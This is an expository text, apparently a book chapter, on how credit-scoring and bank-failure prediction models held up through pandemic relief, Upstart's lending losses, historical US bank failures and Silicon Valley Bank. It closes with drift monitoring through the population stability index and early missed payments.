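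The scorecard that Zhang and Thomas fitted to British companies around the 2008 recession shows roughly how wrong a model could be. Its coefficient on GDP growth was −0.29. British output in the second quarter of 2020 was about 20% below its level a year earlier, and a 20-point fall in growth multiplies the odds of default by e^5.8, or about 330. This would raise a company's predicted risk from 5% to about 95%. No lender would have acted on that figure, but there was no better basis for a forecast in past data, because no earlier recession had come with so much government support.

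Banks did act on milder forecasts. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, American banks set aside about $132 billion for loan losses in 2020, more than double the 2019 amount. In 2021 they took back a net $31 billion.

Some online lenders stopped lending early in the pandemic. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied daily records from a platform that connects small businesses with lenders. Applications more than doubled at their peak in March 2020, and the applicants' credit quality improved, but loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak in the second half of the month. The lenders hardly changed their terms for the businesses most exposed to the pandemic, and they did not shift towards applicants with higher credit scores. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their old models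 until they realised the models no longer applied, and then withdrew.

### Defaults that never reached the records

Relief also changed what lenders recorded as a default. Under the CARES Act, the US relief law of March 2020, a lender could agree to pause or reduce a borrower's payments. If the borrower kept to the agreement and had not been behind before it, the lender had to keep reporting the loan to the credit bureaus as current. The government also paused payments on most federal student loans until the autumn of 2023.

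A borrower on a payment pause cannot fall 90 days behind, even with no income. If 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers lose so much income that they would default without help, and the lender pauses their payments, none of them can fall 90 days behind during the pause.

| What happens to the 100 borrowers | Number | Record during relief | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government payments cover their instalments | 45 | Current | Repay |
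| They pause payments and later recover | 20 | Current | Repay |
| They pause payments and do not recover | 20 | Current | Default |
| They default straight away | 15 | Default | Default |

Without relief, 10% of the 1,000 borrowers would have defaulted. With relief, 3.5% eventually default, but only 1.5% do so while it lasts. The drop from 10% to 3.5% is real but temporary, and the other two points are defaults that relief only delayed. A model refitted on records from the relief period would learn a default rate of 1.5%, but similar people who borrow after relief ends default at close to 10%.

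Pandemic relief also changed the models' inputs. Many households used the money to pay down their credit cards, and paused loans produced no new missed payments, so credit scores rose. The credit bureau Experian put the average American FICO score at 703 in 2019 and 714 in 2021. A borrower with a score of 700 in 2021 could therefore have been riskier than one with the same score in 2019. Bank-account data, which many online lenders use, had the same weakness, because a government payment raises an account balance just as wages do.

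### Upstart's loans beat their targets, then missed them

Upstart arranges loans but does not keep most of them. Banks issue the loans, which typically run three to seven years. According to Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2022, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the issuing banks kept 30% of that year's loans, institutional investors bought 60%, and Upstart funded the other 10%. Its models grew from 23 variables in 2014 to more than 1,500, including employment, education and bank transactions, and moved from logistic regression to gradient boosting. They predict the chance of default in each period of a loan, and these predictions largely determine the interest rate.

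Upstart reported in a filing that default rates on its loans were unusually low from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, then rose above their historical norms as most relief programs expired. It forecast that all the loans it had sold to investors from 2018 to 2020 would meet or beat their target returns, while those from 2021 to mid-2022 were falling short.

Loans issued in early 2021 missed their targets although defaults stayed low until that autumn. A three-year loan from January 2021 spent about nine months under relief and more than two years after it. A loan from early 2019 spent more than half of its three years under relief or in the good economy before the pandemic. Older models had fewer variables and less data but better results than newer ones, mainly because of when their loans were issued.

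Dave Girouard, Upstart's co-founder and chief executive, made this argument in August 2022 in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022). He reported that investors could expect 12 quarterly vintages to beat their targets and five to miss them. An investor who had put the same amount into every vintage since the start of 2018 could expect a gross return of 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%.

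The equal amounts matter because Upstart's lending more than quadrupled in 2021. Suppose that each of the 12 good vintages returns 12% and each of the five bad ones returns 4.5%. The simple average is 9.8%. If each bad vintage is four times as large as each good one, the average return on the money lent is 7.3%, below the target. These individual returns are invented, but larger bad vintages would lower the average whatever the exact figures.

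Girouard also argued that a risk model cannot reliably predict major economic events or policy changes. This defence is fair for the spring of 2020 but weaker for 2021. In March 2021, Congress passed a law that set the extra unemployment benefits to end that September, and Girouard called the rise in defaults that followed "large and expected". A lender that expected the rise could have charged higher interest in advance to cover it.

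### Investors withdraw

S&P Global (2022) reported in March that David Chiaverini, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, had downgraded Upstart's shares. Pools of loans from 2021 appeared to be deteriorating faster than those from the three previous years, and Chiaverini noted that Upstart's model had never been through a true recession. Upstart similarly acknowledged in its 10-K that most of its data came from years of steady growth or from the period of government stimulus.

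Funding from investors became scarce in the second quarter of 2022, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Upstart's dollar loan volume fell by 17% between the third and fourth quarters, and the company lost $108.7 million over the year. It announced two rounds of job cuts, of 7% and 20%, and used more of its own money to fund loans. In its results for the year, Upstart (2023) compared the end of stimulus to "a simulated recession" for its borrowers.

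Several banks also paused or reduced their lending, although Upstart forecast that the loans they had kept would meet or exceed their targets. These loans were mostly to safer borrowers, and the same proportional rise in defaults costs a lender less on safer loans. If defaults rise by half, a 2% annual default rate becomes 3% and a 10% rate becomes 15%, so the lender loses one extra percentage point on the safer loans and five on the riskier ones, before any recoveries. Upstart's better results with banks therefore don't show that its model was more accurate for those borrowers.

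### How the Upstart Macro Index works

Upstart first adjusted its models with outside data such as unemployment and inflation, much as Zhang and Thomas had added economic variables to a scorecard. It then began to estimate the effect of the economy from its own loans. It launched the Upstart Macro Index in March 2023, with figures going back to 2017 (Upstart, 2023). The index is the number of defaults in current conditions divided by the number the same borrowers would have in normal conditions.

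The baseline of 1.0 is the company's own view of the long-run average default rate, and it does not move. A value of 1.25 means 25% more defaults than that average. Upstart (2026) describes the calculation, which has roughly four steps:

1. The model follows every loan month by month and estimates the chance that it will move from one state to another, for example from paid on time to one payment late. Upstart can therefore use early missed payments without waiting the three to five months until they become defaults. If 2% of borrowers normally miss a payment in a month and 30% of those go on to default, a rise in the first figure to 3% raises expected defaults by half at once.
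2. Thousands of variables describe the borrower and the loan. They are there to keep a change in the mix of borrowers from looking like a change in the economy.
3. The date is itself an input, so the model can learn that similar loans did worse in one month than in another.
4. Upstart changes only the date and compares the predictions. If a group of loans has an expected default rate of 8% in normal conditions and 12.2% with the date set to November 2026, the index for that month is about 1.53.

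Upstart then raises or lowers the predicted losses on new loans to match. Suppose investors want to earn 8% a year and expect to lose 8% a year on an applicant in normal conditions. Ignoring fees and recoveries, the interest rate has to be about 16%. At an index of 1.53, the expected loss rises to 12.2% and the rate to about 20%. A riskier applicant with an expected loss of 20% in normal conditions would need to pay about 28%, or 39% at the higher index. Upstart's maximum rate is about 36%, so this applicant would get no loan at the higher index.

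Losses therefore exceed Upstart's predictions when the index rises after a loan is issued. A high index alone doesn't mean that loans are missing their targets, because the prices of recent loans already include it. Loans priced at an index of 1.0 and repaid while the index averages 1.5 will default about 50% more often than predicted, however well the model ranks borrowers.

Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53 on November 3, 2026, up from 1.49 in October. It has been above 1.0 since early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024. The company also revises past months. When it published the April 2026 figure of 1.46, Upstart (2026) lowered March from 1.42 to 1.37, February from 1.36 to 1.35 and January from 1.39 to 1.37. The March revision is small, about 3.5% of predicted defaults, but Upstart had to price loans before it knew the revised figure.

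### A model that reacted too strongly

In the third quarter of 2025, the index rose by almost 0.2 points before falling back. Upstart's model responded by charging more and approving fewer people. The conversion rate, the share of loan inquiries that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications reached their highest level in more than three years.

In its results announcement, Upstart (2025) quoted Girouard as saying that the system was "performing exactly as designed". On the call with analysts, he said the model was "maybe overreacting" and that overreacting was better than underreacting (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the episode partly to real volatility in the economy and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. Gu expected changes made since the start of the quarter to halve the unwanted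 monthly swings in conversion that came from calibration.

An index built on early missed payments always varies partly by chance. If 1,000 borrowers newly miss a payment in an average month, chance typically moves that number by about 32, or 3%, which would move an index of 1.5 by about 0.05. This is too small to explain a rise of 0.2, so the economy or the design of the model must have contributed more, unless the sample behind the index was much smaller.

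American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation "confusing" and at odds with the wider market. The company's loan volume was $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and its shares fell 14.8%.

Upstart had made the opposite mistake in 2021, when its prices did not allow for a rise in defaults. A lender that updates quickly will sometimes respond to noise, as LendingClub's yearly recalibration may have done in Rahman and Tabassum's test, and one that updates slowly will miss real changes. When Upstart overreacts, it loses fees on loans it never makes, but when it underreacts, its investors lose money and it can then lose its funding. Girouard's preference therefore makes sense for the company, though it also harms the applicants Upstart refuses.

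### Errors that look like the economy

Upstart says its model still separated good borrowers from bad ones in 2021 and 2022, but the economy changed the default rate for everyone. This would be a base-rate shift that left the ranking of borrowers intact.

As evidence for the ranking, Girouard presented a table of almost two million loans issued from 2018 to 2021, sorted by FICO score and by Upstart's risk grade. Default rates rose steadily across the risk grades but differed little between FICO scores within a grade. Girouard concluded that the model separated risk five times as precisely as FICO and had "never been more accurate".

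The table can't support the second claim, because it combines four years of loans and doesn't show whether the grades separated borrowers better or worse in the last year. The comparison with FICO also favors Upstart, because the table includes only people who got a loan. Applicants with low FICO scores usually needed strong results on Upstart's other variables to get one, so those who did are safer than their scores suggest. This makes FICO look less useful than it would be among all applicants.

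The claim about the economy is harder to test because the index that measures the economy's effect comes from the same model. Breeden's work on loan data showed that a steady decline in the quality of new borrowers can look like a worsening economy. Suppose that Upstart's borrowers become riskier every year in a way its variables do not record, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of default for each new annual vintage. A model with inputs for date and age but not for this change can fit the data equally well by adding 0.1 a year to the effect of the date and subtracting 0.1 a year from the effect of age. After four years, the estimated effect of the economy has risen by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5. The index could therefore be near its current level even if the economy had not changed.

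Upstart argues that its thousands of variables control for changes in borrowers. They can control only for changes that they capture, and Upstart's own filing describes one that they missed at first. In the third quarter of 2021, the company changed its models because fraud on its platform had increased. Fraudulent loans issued before the change would have defaulted soon afterwards, around the time relief ended, so the index could have counted some of those defaults as an effect of the economy. Upstart didn't disclose in the filing how many there were.

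The Federal Reserve's delinquency rate for consumer loans at commercial banks provides a rough outside check on Upstart's index. The rate was about 2.7% in 2024, roughly 10% higher than in early 2020, when it was 2.46%. Upstart's index peaked in 2024 at 68% above its baseline.

The gap could exist even if the index is right, because banks' customers are safer on average and the bank figure includes credit cards and car loans. Borrowers also choose which debts to pay first. Bao and Huang (2021) found in *Shadow banking in a crisis* that the delinquency rate on Chinese online loans tripled after the outbreak, while the rate on bank loans did not change significantly. People who had both kinds of loan gave priority to the bank. A shock that barely shows in bank figures can therefore be severe for an online lender. But in that case the index measures the economy's effect on one lender's customers,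 and its baseline may no longer describe them. The index has stayed above 1.0, its "normal" level, for nearly five years, even though US unemployment was only 4.3% in April 2026.

Upstart also points out that the index moves closely with the savings rate, inflation and interest rates. But the published series covers less than ten years and includes only one pandemic and one burst of inflation, so a close match could easily arise by chance or because all of these series trended over the same few years.

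### LendingClub's grades in the pandemic

Jagtiani and colleagues provide independent evidence on ranking from another online lender, LendingClub, which graded each loan from A to G using data beyond the credit score. They checked whether about 2.5 million loans issued from 2014 to 2019 fell 60 days behind within two years. The grades alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.601 for FICO scores combined with local economic conditions.

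They then repeated the analysis on the roughly one million loans still outstanding in March 2020, following them to November 2021. The grades again ranked borrowers better than FICO scores did, although the AUC was slightly lower. Worse grades still had higher odds of default, but the differences between grades shrank. The table shows each grade's odds of default relative to grade A, calculated from the coefficients of the grades-only model.

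| Grade | Odds relative to A, first two years of the loan | Odds relative to A, March 2020–November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| C | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| D | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| E | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| F | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| G | 15.4 | 7.1 |

Part of this narrowing would have happened without a pandemic. The loans in the second test were already months or years old, and the weakest borrowers in the low grades had often defaulted before that test began. LendingClub also offered hardship plans, which would have kept some struggling borrowers out of the default count. Relief may have caused the rest of the narrowing by helping risky borrowers most. Local unemployment predicted default in the first test but not in the second, probably because unemployment benefits were larger.

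Upstart's filing describes the same effect in reverse, since the end of relief raised default rates most among its riskier borrowers. A model trained on the relief period would have underestimated the differences in risk between borrowers, and interest rates based on it would have been too low for the riskiest ones. Loans to those borrowers were mostly the ones that investors bought, and they were the loans that missed their targets. If the model did underestimate these differences, the error was more than a base-rate shift, and multiplying every borrower's risk by one index could not fully correct it, even though the ranking of borrowers held.

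Jagtiani and colleagues conclude that the grades continued to work in adverse conditions, but the conditions were mostly favorable for repayment. The annual default rate of LendingClub borrowers with FICO scores below 680 was 8% in 2017 and 5% or less in 2020 and 2021. The data end in November 2021, just as Upstart's defaults were rising.

Upstart's account could be tested directly by applying one frozen version of its model to loans issued in 2019, 2021 and 2023 and comparing the AUC for each year at the same loan age. A stable AUC would support the company's claim about ranking, while a falling AUC would mean that some of the effect Upstart's index is used to attribute to the economy is due to the model.

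## Bank failures from 1863 to 2024, a case where prediction held

Most of the models covered so far became less accurate when the economy, the law or lenders' behaviour changed. Models of American bank failures are the best counterexample. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) found in *Failing Banks* that a few figures from banks' published accounts predict failure well from 1863 to 2024, a period that began before the United States had the Federal Reserve (founded in 1913) or federal deposit insurance (1933). The 2025 working paper of the same title gives the tests in detail.

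### The model

Correia and colleagues collected the accounts of about 37,000 banks, of which 5,120 failed. The early data cover national banks, which hold a federal charter, and include 2,887 failures before 1935. The modern data cover all commercial banks from 1959 and include 2,233 failures. The researchers counted a bank as failed if the authorities put it into receivership or sold it as a failing bank. They did not count banks that stopped paying out cash during a panic and later reopened.

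The model predicts whether a bank will fail within *h* years:

P(failure) = α + β₁ × insolvency + β₂ × funding + β₃ × (insolvency × funding) + β₄ × growth + β₅ × economy

Correia and colleagues also control for the bank's age. They treat the weighted sum itself as a probability, which can produce values slightly below zero, but a logit version gave similar results. They had to measure the first two inputs differently in the two periods.

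| Input | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency risk | Retained profits / equity | Net income / total assets |
| Costly funding | Borrowing other than deposits / total assets | Time deposits and other borrowing / total assets |
| Growth | Change in the bank's assets over three years | Same |
| Economy | Growth in GDP and inflation over three years | Same |

Time deposits lock in savings for a fixed term and pay more interest than current accounts. A bank that relies on them, or on loans from other institutions, has higher costs and more demanding creditors. The interaction term β₃ allows weak profits to raise the predicted risk of failure more at such a bank. In both periods, a bank among the worst 5% on both measures had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with an average of 2.5% in the early period and 1% in the modern one.

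### Predicting each year from the years before

For the forward test, Correia and colleagues fitted the model to the first ten years of each period and predicted the next failures. They then repeatedly added a year of data, refitted the model and predicted again until the end of the period. The table compares the AUC of these forecasts with the AUC of a model fitted to the whole period.

| Model | 1863–1934, whole period | 1863–1934, forward test | 1959–2024, whole period | 1959–2024, forward test |
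|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency risk only, one year ahead | 0.684 | 0.774 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Costly funding only, one year ahead | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.792 |
| All inputs, one year ahead | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| All inputs, three years ahead | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.869 |
| All inputs, five years ahead | 0.739 | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.805 |

The full model did almost as well on years not used to fit it. Some of the early forward tests gave better results than the whole-period model. That can happen because the forward tests leave out the first ten years, and because yearly refitting lets the coefficients change with conditions, while the whole-period model uses one set for seven decades.

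Even a model with an AUC of 0.95 raises many false alarms when failures are this rare. If a supervisor accepts flagging 10% of healthy banks, the modern model catches 92% of failures. Among 10,000 banks with the average failure rate of 0.34%, it would flag 31 of the 34 banks that fail and about 1,000 healthy ones, so only 3% of the flagged banks would fail within the year. The list is still useful to a supervisor deciding which banks to examine.

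The model ranked banks about as well in crises as in other years, as measured by AUC. The predicted number of failures was less reliable. Correia and colleagues averaged the forecasts for all banks in each year and compared them with the actual failure rate. In the modern period, the actual rate moved almost one for one with the average forecast, and the forecasts explained 81% of the variation. In 1874–1934, a predicted rate of 2% went with an actual rate of about 3.2%, mostly because far more banks failed in 1930–33 than the model predicted. Losses and withdrawals may have spread from one bank to another, which a model of individual banks cannot capture.

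### The same kind of cause, different coefficients

These results need careful reading because the better single predictor changed over time. It was costly funding before 1934 and, by a wide margin, insolvency risk after 1959. Correia and colleagues suggest that early accounts were less informative because loose rules let banks delay recording bad loans. A bank's need to borrow on expensive terms could therefore reveal trouble sooner than its reported profits did.

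Banks failed for the same kind of reason throughout the period. They lost money, mostly on loans, and turned to more expensive funding beforehand. But a frozen model also needs the same inputs, measured the same way, and coefficients that still apply, and *Failing Banks* doesn't test whether these conditions hold. The modern formula could not score a bank from 1900, because national banks did not have to report their income then.

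The forward test also refits the model every year on all the data from earlier years, so by 2008 the data included the more than 1,000 failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s. But the researchers chose the model's inputs knowing how the whole history turned out.

This makes the result different from Altman's or Ohlson's, whose original coefficients researchers kept using for decades. It is closer to what a careful lender does, and it is good evidence that regular refitting can work when the inputs stay relevant.

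### Formulas from the 1980s in the 2008 crisis

Other researchers have come closer to testing an old model without refitting it. American supervisors use the CAMELS system to rate banks on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In *Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2012), Cole and White found that accounting measures of these, together with commercial real estate lending, explained the bank failures of 2009 very well, as they had those of 1985–92. Securities backed by home mortgages did not play a significant role. But Cole and White fitted their model to the new crisis, so their result is again evidence that the same kinds of weakness lead to failure, rather than a test of whether the old model still predicts it.

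Cole and Wu (2010), in *Is hazard or probit more accurate in predicting financial distress?*, fitted a probit, a close relative of the logit, to bank failures from the earlier crisis. They applied it with the same coefficients to banks' financial accounts from the end of 2008 and found it highly accurate for failures in 2009 and the first half of 2010. They had not expected this, because the number of banks had fallen by a third since 1990 and many now sold their mortgages instead of holding them.

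Goenner (2020), in *Uncertain times and early predictions of bank failure*, ran a similar test and also kept the old cut-off. The formula identified 106 of the 129 banks (82%) that failed within a year of the end of 2008. A second model, which estimated how long banks would survive, classed 2.0% of banks as critical and 7.0% as unhealthy. Of all banks, 1.7% actually failed within a year and another 3.9% failed later in the crisis. At least three in eight of the banks the second model flagged therefore survived, but a supervisor in early 2009 would have had a good idea of the scale of the problem.

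These tests started late, however, because by the end of 2008 house prices had been falling for two years and many bad loans were already in the accounts. In *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses*, Balla, Mazur and colleagues (2017) started before each crisis, with the accounts of small banks at the end of 1985 and the end of 2006. They fitted a probit model for each date to the failures of the following seven years, then swapped the coefficients between the two models. Both models also included the actual rise in unemployment and fall in house prices in each bank's state.

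| Coefficients from | Applied to | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–92 crisis | Banks of 2006 | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 2007–13 crisis | Banks of 1985 | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The older coefficients predicted about 60% too many failures in the later crisis, and the newer ones missed about three-quarters of the failures in the earlier crisis. Some of those misses were unavoidable, because the newer model had no input for the collapse in oil prices that hurt banks in Texas and other oil states in the 1980s.

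Most of the predictors were the same in both crises, but their weights changed. Adding five percentage points of capital to every bank would have cut the predicted failure rate from 6.2% to 2.2% with the older coefficients, and only from 4.7% to 3.4% with the newer ones. Construction and land development loans had a modest effect in the first crisis and the largest effect of any variable in the second. These loans had grown from 4% to 22% of failed banks' assets.

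The frozen formulas therefore seem to have kept much of their ability to identify weak banks, at least over a one-year horizon, but the predicted level of failures was badly wrong over seven years. Laws may explain some of the change, because capital requirements rose in the early 1990s and the government supported banks on a large scale after 2008.

### Slow decline and late reactions

Banks usually take years to fail. In the modern data, bad loans rise by ten percentage points in the five years before failure, and equity as a share of assets falls by eight percentage points as failure approaches. Across both periods, the typical failing bank first grew quickly. Its assets rose 34% in real terms between ten and three years before failure. Annual accounts are frequent enough to show such a gradual decline.

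Depositors also react late. Before deposit insurance, they lost an average of 34% of their money when a national bank failed. At that loss rate, an uninsured depositor in a bank with a 40% chance of failing within three years, or about 16% a year, would need roughly five percentage points of extra interest a year to cover the expected loss. According to Correia and colleagues, about a third of the banks that failed before 1934 had a predicted risk at least that high a year earlier, but hardly any national bank paid such rates in 1929. Runs were common (deposits fell by an average of 14% just before failure in 1880–1934), but failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them.

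Since 1934, insured depositors have had little reason to leave a failing bank, and money even flows into such banks. Supervisors now largely decide when a bank closes, and their delay also makes failure easier to predict, because a bank may in effect have failed before it closes. Failures after the 2008 crisis did not peak until 2010. In the crisis of 1986–92, according to Balla and colleagues, the average failed bank had capital of −2.0% of assets in the last quarter before it closed.

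Congress tried to end such delays in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action. A bank whose capital falls to 2% of assets or less must raise more or close within 90 days. In 2007–13 the average failed bank still had capital of 1.4%, so supervisors acted sooner. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation lost about 26% of the failed banks' assets (net of equity), compared with 21% in the earlier crisis. The banks' accounts had greatly overstated the value of their loans. Balla and colleagues also found that banks that had recorded a lot of interest as earned but not yet received were more likely to fail in both crises, probably because some were treating bad loans as good.

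Such a model predicts failures well partly because people have not acted on its predictions. If depositors or supervisors had used it every quarter, they would have closed weak banks or forced them to raise capital earlier, and the long decline that the model relies on would be shorter. Correia and colleagues recommend using the predictions to intervene early. If that worked, the AUC would fall even though the model was no worse.

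### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 10, 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve. Its customers, mostly technology companies and their investors, had withdrawn about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, the day before. By comparison, only 3% of the banks that failed from 1993 to 2024 lost more than a fifth of their deposits between their last financial statements and closure. Signature Bank failed on March 12 and First Republic in May.

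Silicon Valley Bank had made few bad loans. It had grown fast and put much of the new money into long-term securities while interest rates were low, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). When rates rose, these securities lost value because new ones paid more. Accounting rules let a bank carry securities at cost if it intends to keep them until they mature, so the loss did not reduce Silicon Valley Bank's reported income.

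*Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), a summary by Correia and colleagues on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, mentions the run on Silicon Valley Bank but gives no score for the bank. Its parent company's 2022 financial statements allow a rough one. Net income was about 0.8% of assets, somewhat below the average for US banks but far from a loss. Time deposits and borrowing were only a little over a tenth of assets, because most customers kept their money in ordinary accounts. The bank therefore looked sound on the model's two main inputs.

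Silicon Valley Bank's assets had tripled in three years. In the data behind *Failing Banks*, fast growth predicts failure three to five years ahead, but over one year the riskiest banks are those growing slowly or shrinking. A one-year forecast made at the end of 2022 would almost certainly have put Silicon Valley Bank among the safer banks.

Supervisors did no better than the model. MUFG (2023), a Japanese banking group, noted in a research note that Silicon Valley Bank was not among the 39 banks on the official problem list at the end of 2022. Rosengren and Comati's *Failure of SVB Oversight* argues that American supervision encourages tough action once risks have turned into losses, but too little action when banks first take those risks. The model has the same weakness because its main input is reported income.

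But the information was public. The company's accounts showed equity of about $16 billion and, in the notes, unrecorded losses of about $15 billion on the securities it carried at cost. Subtracting those losses cuts its equity from 7.6% of assets to less than 1%. The economist Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's regulatory reports were enough to show that it was probably insolvent at market prices and at risk of a run. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit.

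In one sense, this fits Correia and colleagues' explanation. The bank had suffered real losses and depended on creditors who could leave, and its depositors did not react until months after the losses appeared in its accounts. The measurement failed because net income did not include the losses and the funding measure counted uninsured current accounts as stable. That assumption works for most modern banks because the government insures their depositors, but this bank's depositors were more like those of the 1920s.

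If the model had ranked all three of the big 2023 failures as the safest banks in the country, the modern AUC would be only about 0.001 lower, even though the three held more than $500 billion in assets. They are three of more than 2,200 failures, and the AUC counts each failure equally. Silicon Valley Bank therefore counts no more than any of the hundreds of small banks that failed in 2008–10.

A model that used equity at market prices instead of income would raise many false alarms. Columbia Business School reports an estimate that US banks' assets lost about $2 trillion in value as interest rates rose. Nearly all of those banks survived. In a 2023 study, Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru estimated that a tenth of banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank, but only about 1% relied more on uninsured depositors. Failure seems to have depended on the combination of large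 losses and uninsured deposits, and Correia and colleagues' model includes the same interaction between weak solvency and unstable funding.

The coefficients of such a model would be hard to estimate from the modern data, which contain very few failures of this kind. The largest earlier wave of losses from rising interest rates hit American savings and loan associations around 1980, but the modern data exclude them because they were not commercial banks.

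## What monitoring can detect before defaults arrive

Yearly refitting kept the bank-failure forecasts accurate partly because a bank's failure becomes public as soon as it happens. A lender with 24-month loans has to wait much longer to learn which borrowers default, so it watches other signals in the meantime. The earliest signals contain the least information about default.

| Time after lending | What the lender can see | What it can detect |
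|---|---|---|
| Same day | Applicants' characteristics and scores | A change in the mix of borrowers |
| One to six months | Early missed payments | A probable change in the level of default |
| One to two years or more | Defaults | Errors in calibration, and later in ranking |

### The population stability index

On the first day, a lender can compare today's applicants with those used to build the model. The population stability index (PSI) does this by dividing a score or an input into bands:

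PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln( new share / old share )

The PSI is summed over all the score bands. A band adds to the PSI whether its share rises or falls, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The table shows the calculation for an invented portfolio with five bands.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
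| Lowest | 10% | 15% | 0.020 | 12% |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 6% |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 0.007 | 3% |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Highest | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.052 | |

A PSI of 0.052 is below 0.10, the customary warning threshold. If each band keeps its default rate, the portfolio's default rate rises from 3.95% to 4.63%, and the model predicts this increase correctly.

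If the shares stay at their old values and every borrower's odds of default double, the PSI is zero, but the portfolio's default rate rises from 3.95% to 7.4%.

The PSI doesn't use outcomes, so it can detect a covariate shift but not a base-rate shift or a concept shift. It also covers only what the lender records. In the subprime boom, lenders stopped collecting information that had never been in the loan file, and the PSI could not have detected that change.

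### Where the warning lines come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name of the population stability index (PSI) and its customary limits to a 1994 work by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these limits from a particular size of shift or number of borrowers. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that lenders apply them without reference to error rates.

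PSI depends on the number of borrowers because the share in each band varies by chance. If nothing has changed, n × PSI for n borrowers in B bands roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so the average PSI is about (B − 1)/n. With ten bands, that is about 0.18 for 50 borrowers and 0.0009 for 10,000.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several cases, with equal shares in every band at the start. The table shows how often the PSI reached 0.25.

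| Borrowers | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | True PSI of 0.10, 5 bands | True PSI of 0.10, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The false alarms in small portfolios are a clear fault, and they become more likely when a lender monitors many inputs. With 100 borrowers, ten bands and 20 independent inputs, the chance that at least one PSI reaches 0.25 is about 16% at each check. Potgieter and colleagues also criticize the 0.25 limit because it almost never detects a real shift among 500 borrowers. That criticism is weaker, because a true PSI of 0.10 is at the bottom of Lewis's range for investigation and should not trigger a rebuild of the model.

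With a large sample, an ordinary significance test can flag changes too small to matter. With a million borrowers and ten bands, a chi-square test at the 5% level would flag a PSI of 0.00002. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), Du Pisanie and Visagie therefore proposed testing whether the change exceeds a limit that the lender sets.

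Potgieter and colleagues similarly propose that the lender choose δ, the largest change it will tolerate in any band's share of the portfolio. If default rates within the bands stay the same, the portfolio's default rate cannot change by more than δ times the sum of those rates. In the example, the largest change in a band's share is 5 points and the band default rates add up to 23%, so the limit is 1.15 points. The actual change was 0.68 points. A lender can compare this limit with its profit margin, which it cannot do with a PSI.

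The population stability index (PSI) also depends on the baseline year. Taffler's British score flagged 14% of companies in 1979 and 42% in 2002. If companies are grouped only as flagged or unflagged, the PSI between those years is about 0.42. But the flagged share rose by little more than one percentage point in an average year, which gives a year-to-year PSI of about 0.001. A lender that compared each year only with the year before would probably have had no warning.

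### Large drift with little harm

Inputs can also change a lot while the model continues to rank borrowers well. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained a gradient-boosting model on LendingClub loans issued from 2007 to 2016, tuned it on 2017 loans and tested it on 2018 loans.

| | 2017 loans | 2018 loans |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, share of card limits used | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| PSI, interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
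| AUC | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Default rate | 23.1% | 15.8% |

The PSI for card use passed Lewis's threshold for rebuilding the model, but the AUC did not fall. Tiwari concludes that drift in the inputs alone does not show that a model has degraded. A large PSI can be harmless if the input has little weight in the model, or if the model predicts correctly for the new values. Card use was not among the model's five most influential inputs.

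The model predicted the level of default less accurately. Tiwari had adjusted its probabilities without using any 2018 outcomes, and the average calibration error on the 2018 loans was 5.9 points.

The 2018 figures also come from an unusual group of loans. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had repaid or that LendingClub had written off, which left 56,311 from 2018 and 169,300 from 2017. Few loans from 2018 had reached the end of their term, so most of those in the sample ended early. People who repay early probably use less of their card limits, which may explain part of the PSI and of the fall in the default rate.

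### Missed payments and first defaults

The first evidence about repayment is a missed payment. Suppose that in past vintages 1.5% of loans were 30 days late after three months, and four times as many, 6%, defaulted within 24 months. If 2.4% of a new vintage are 30 days late after three months, the lender can apply the same ratio to forecast a 9.6% default rate, 21 months before the final figure is known.

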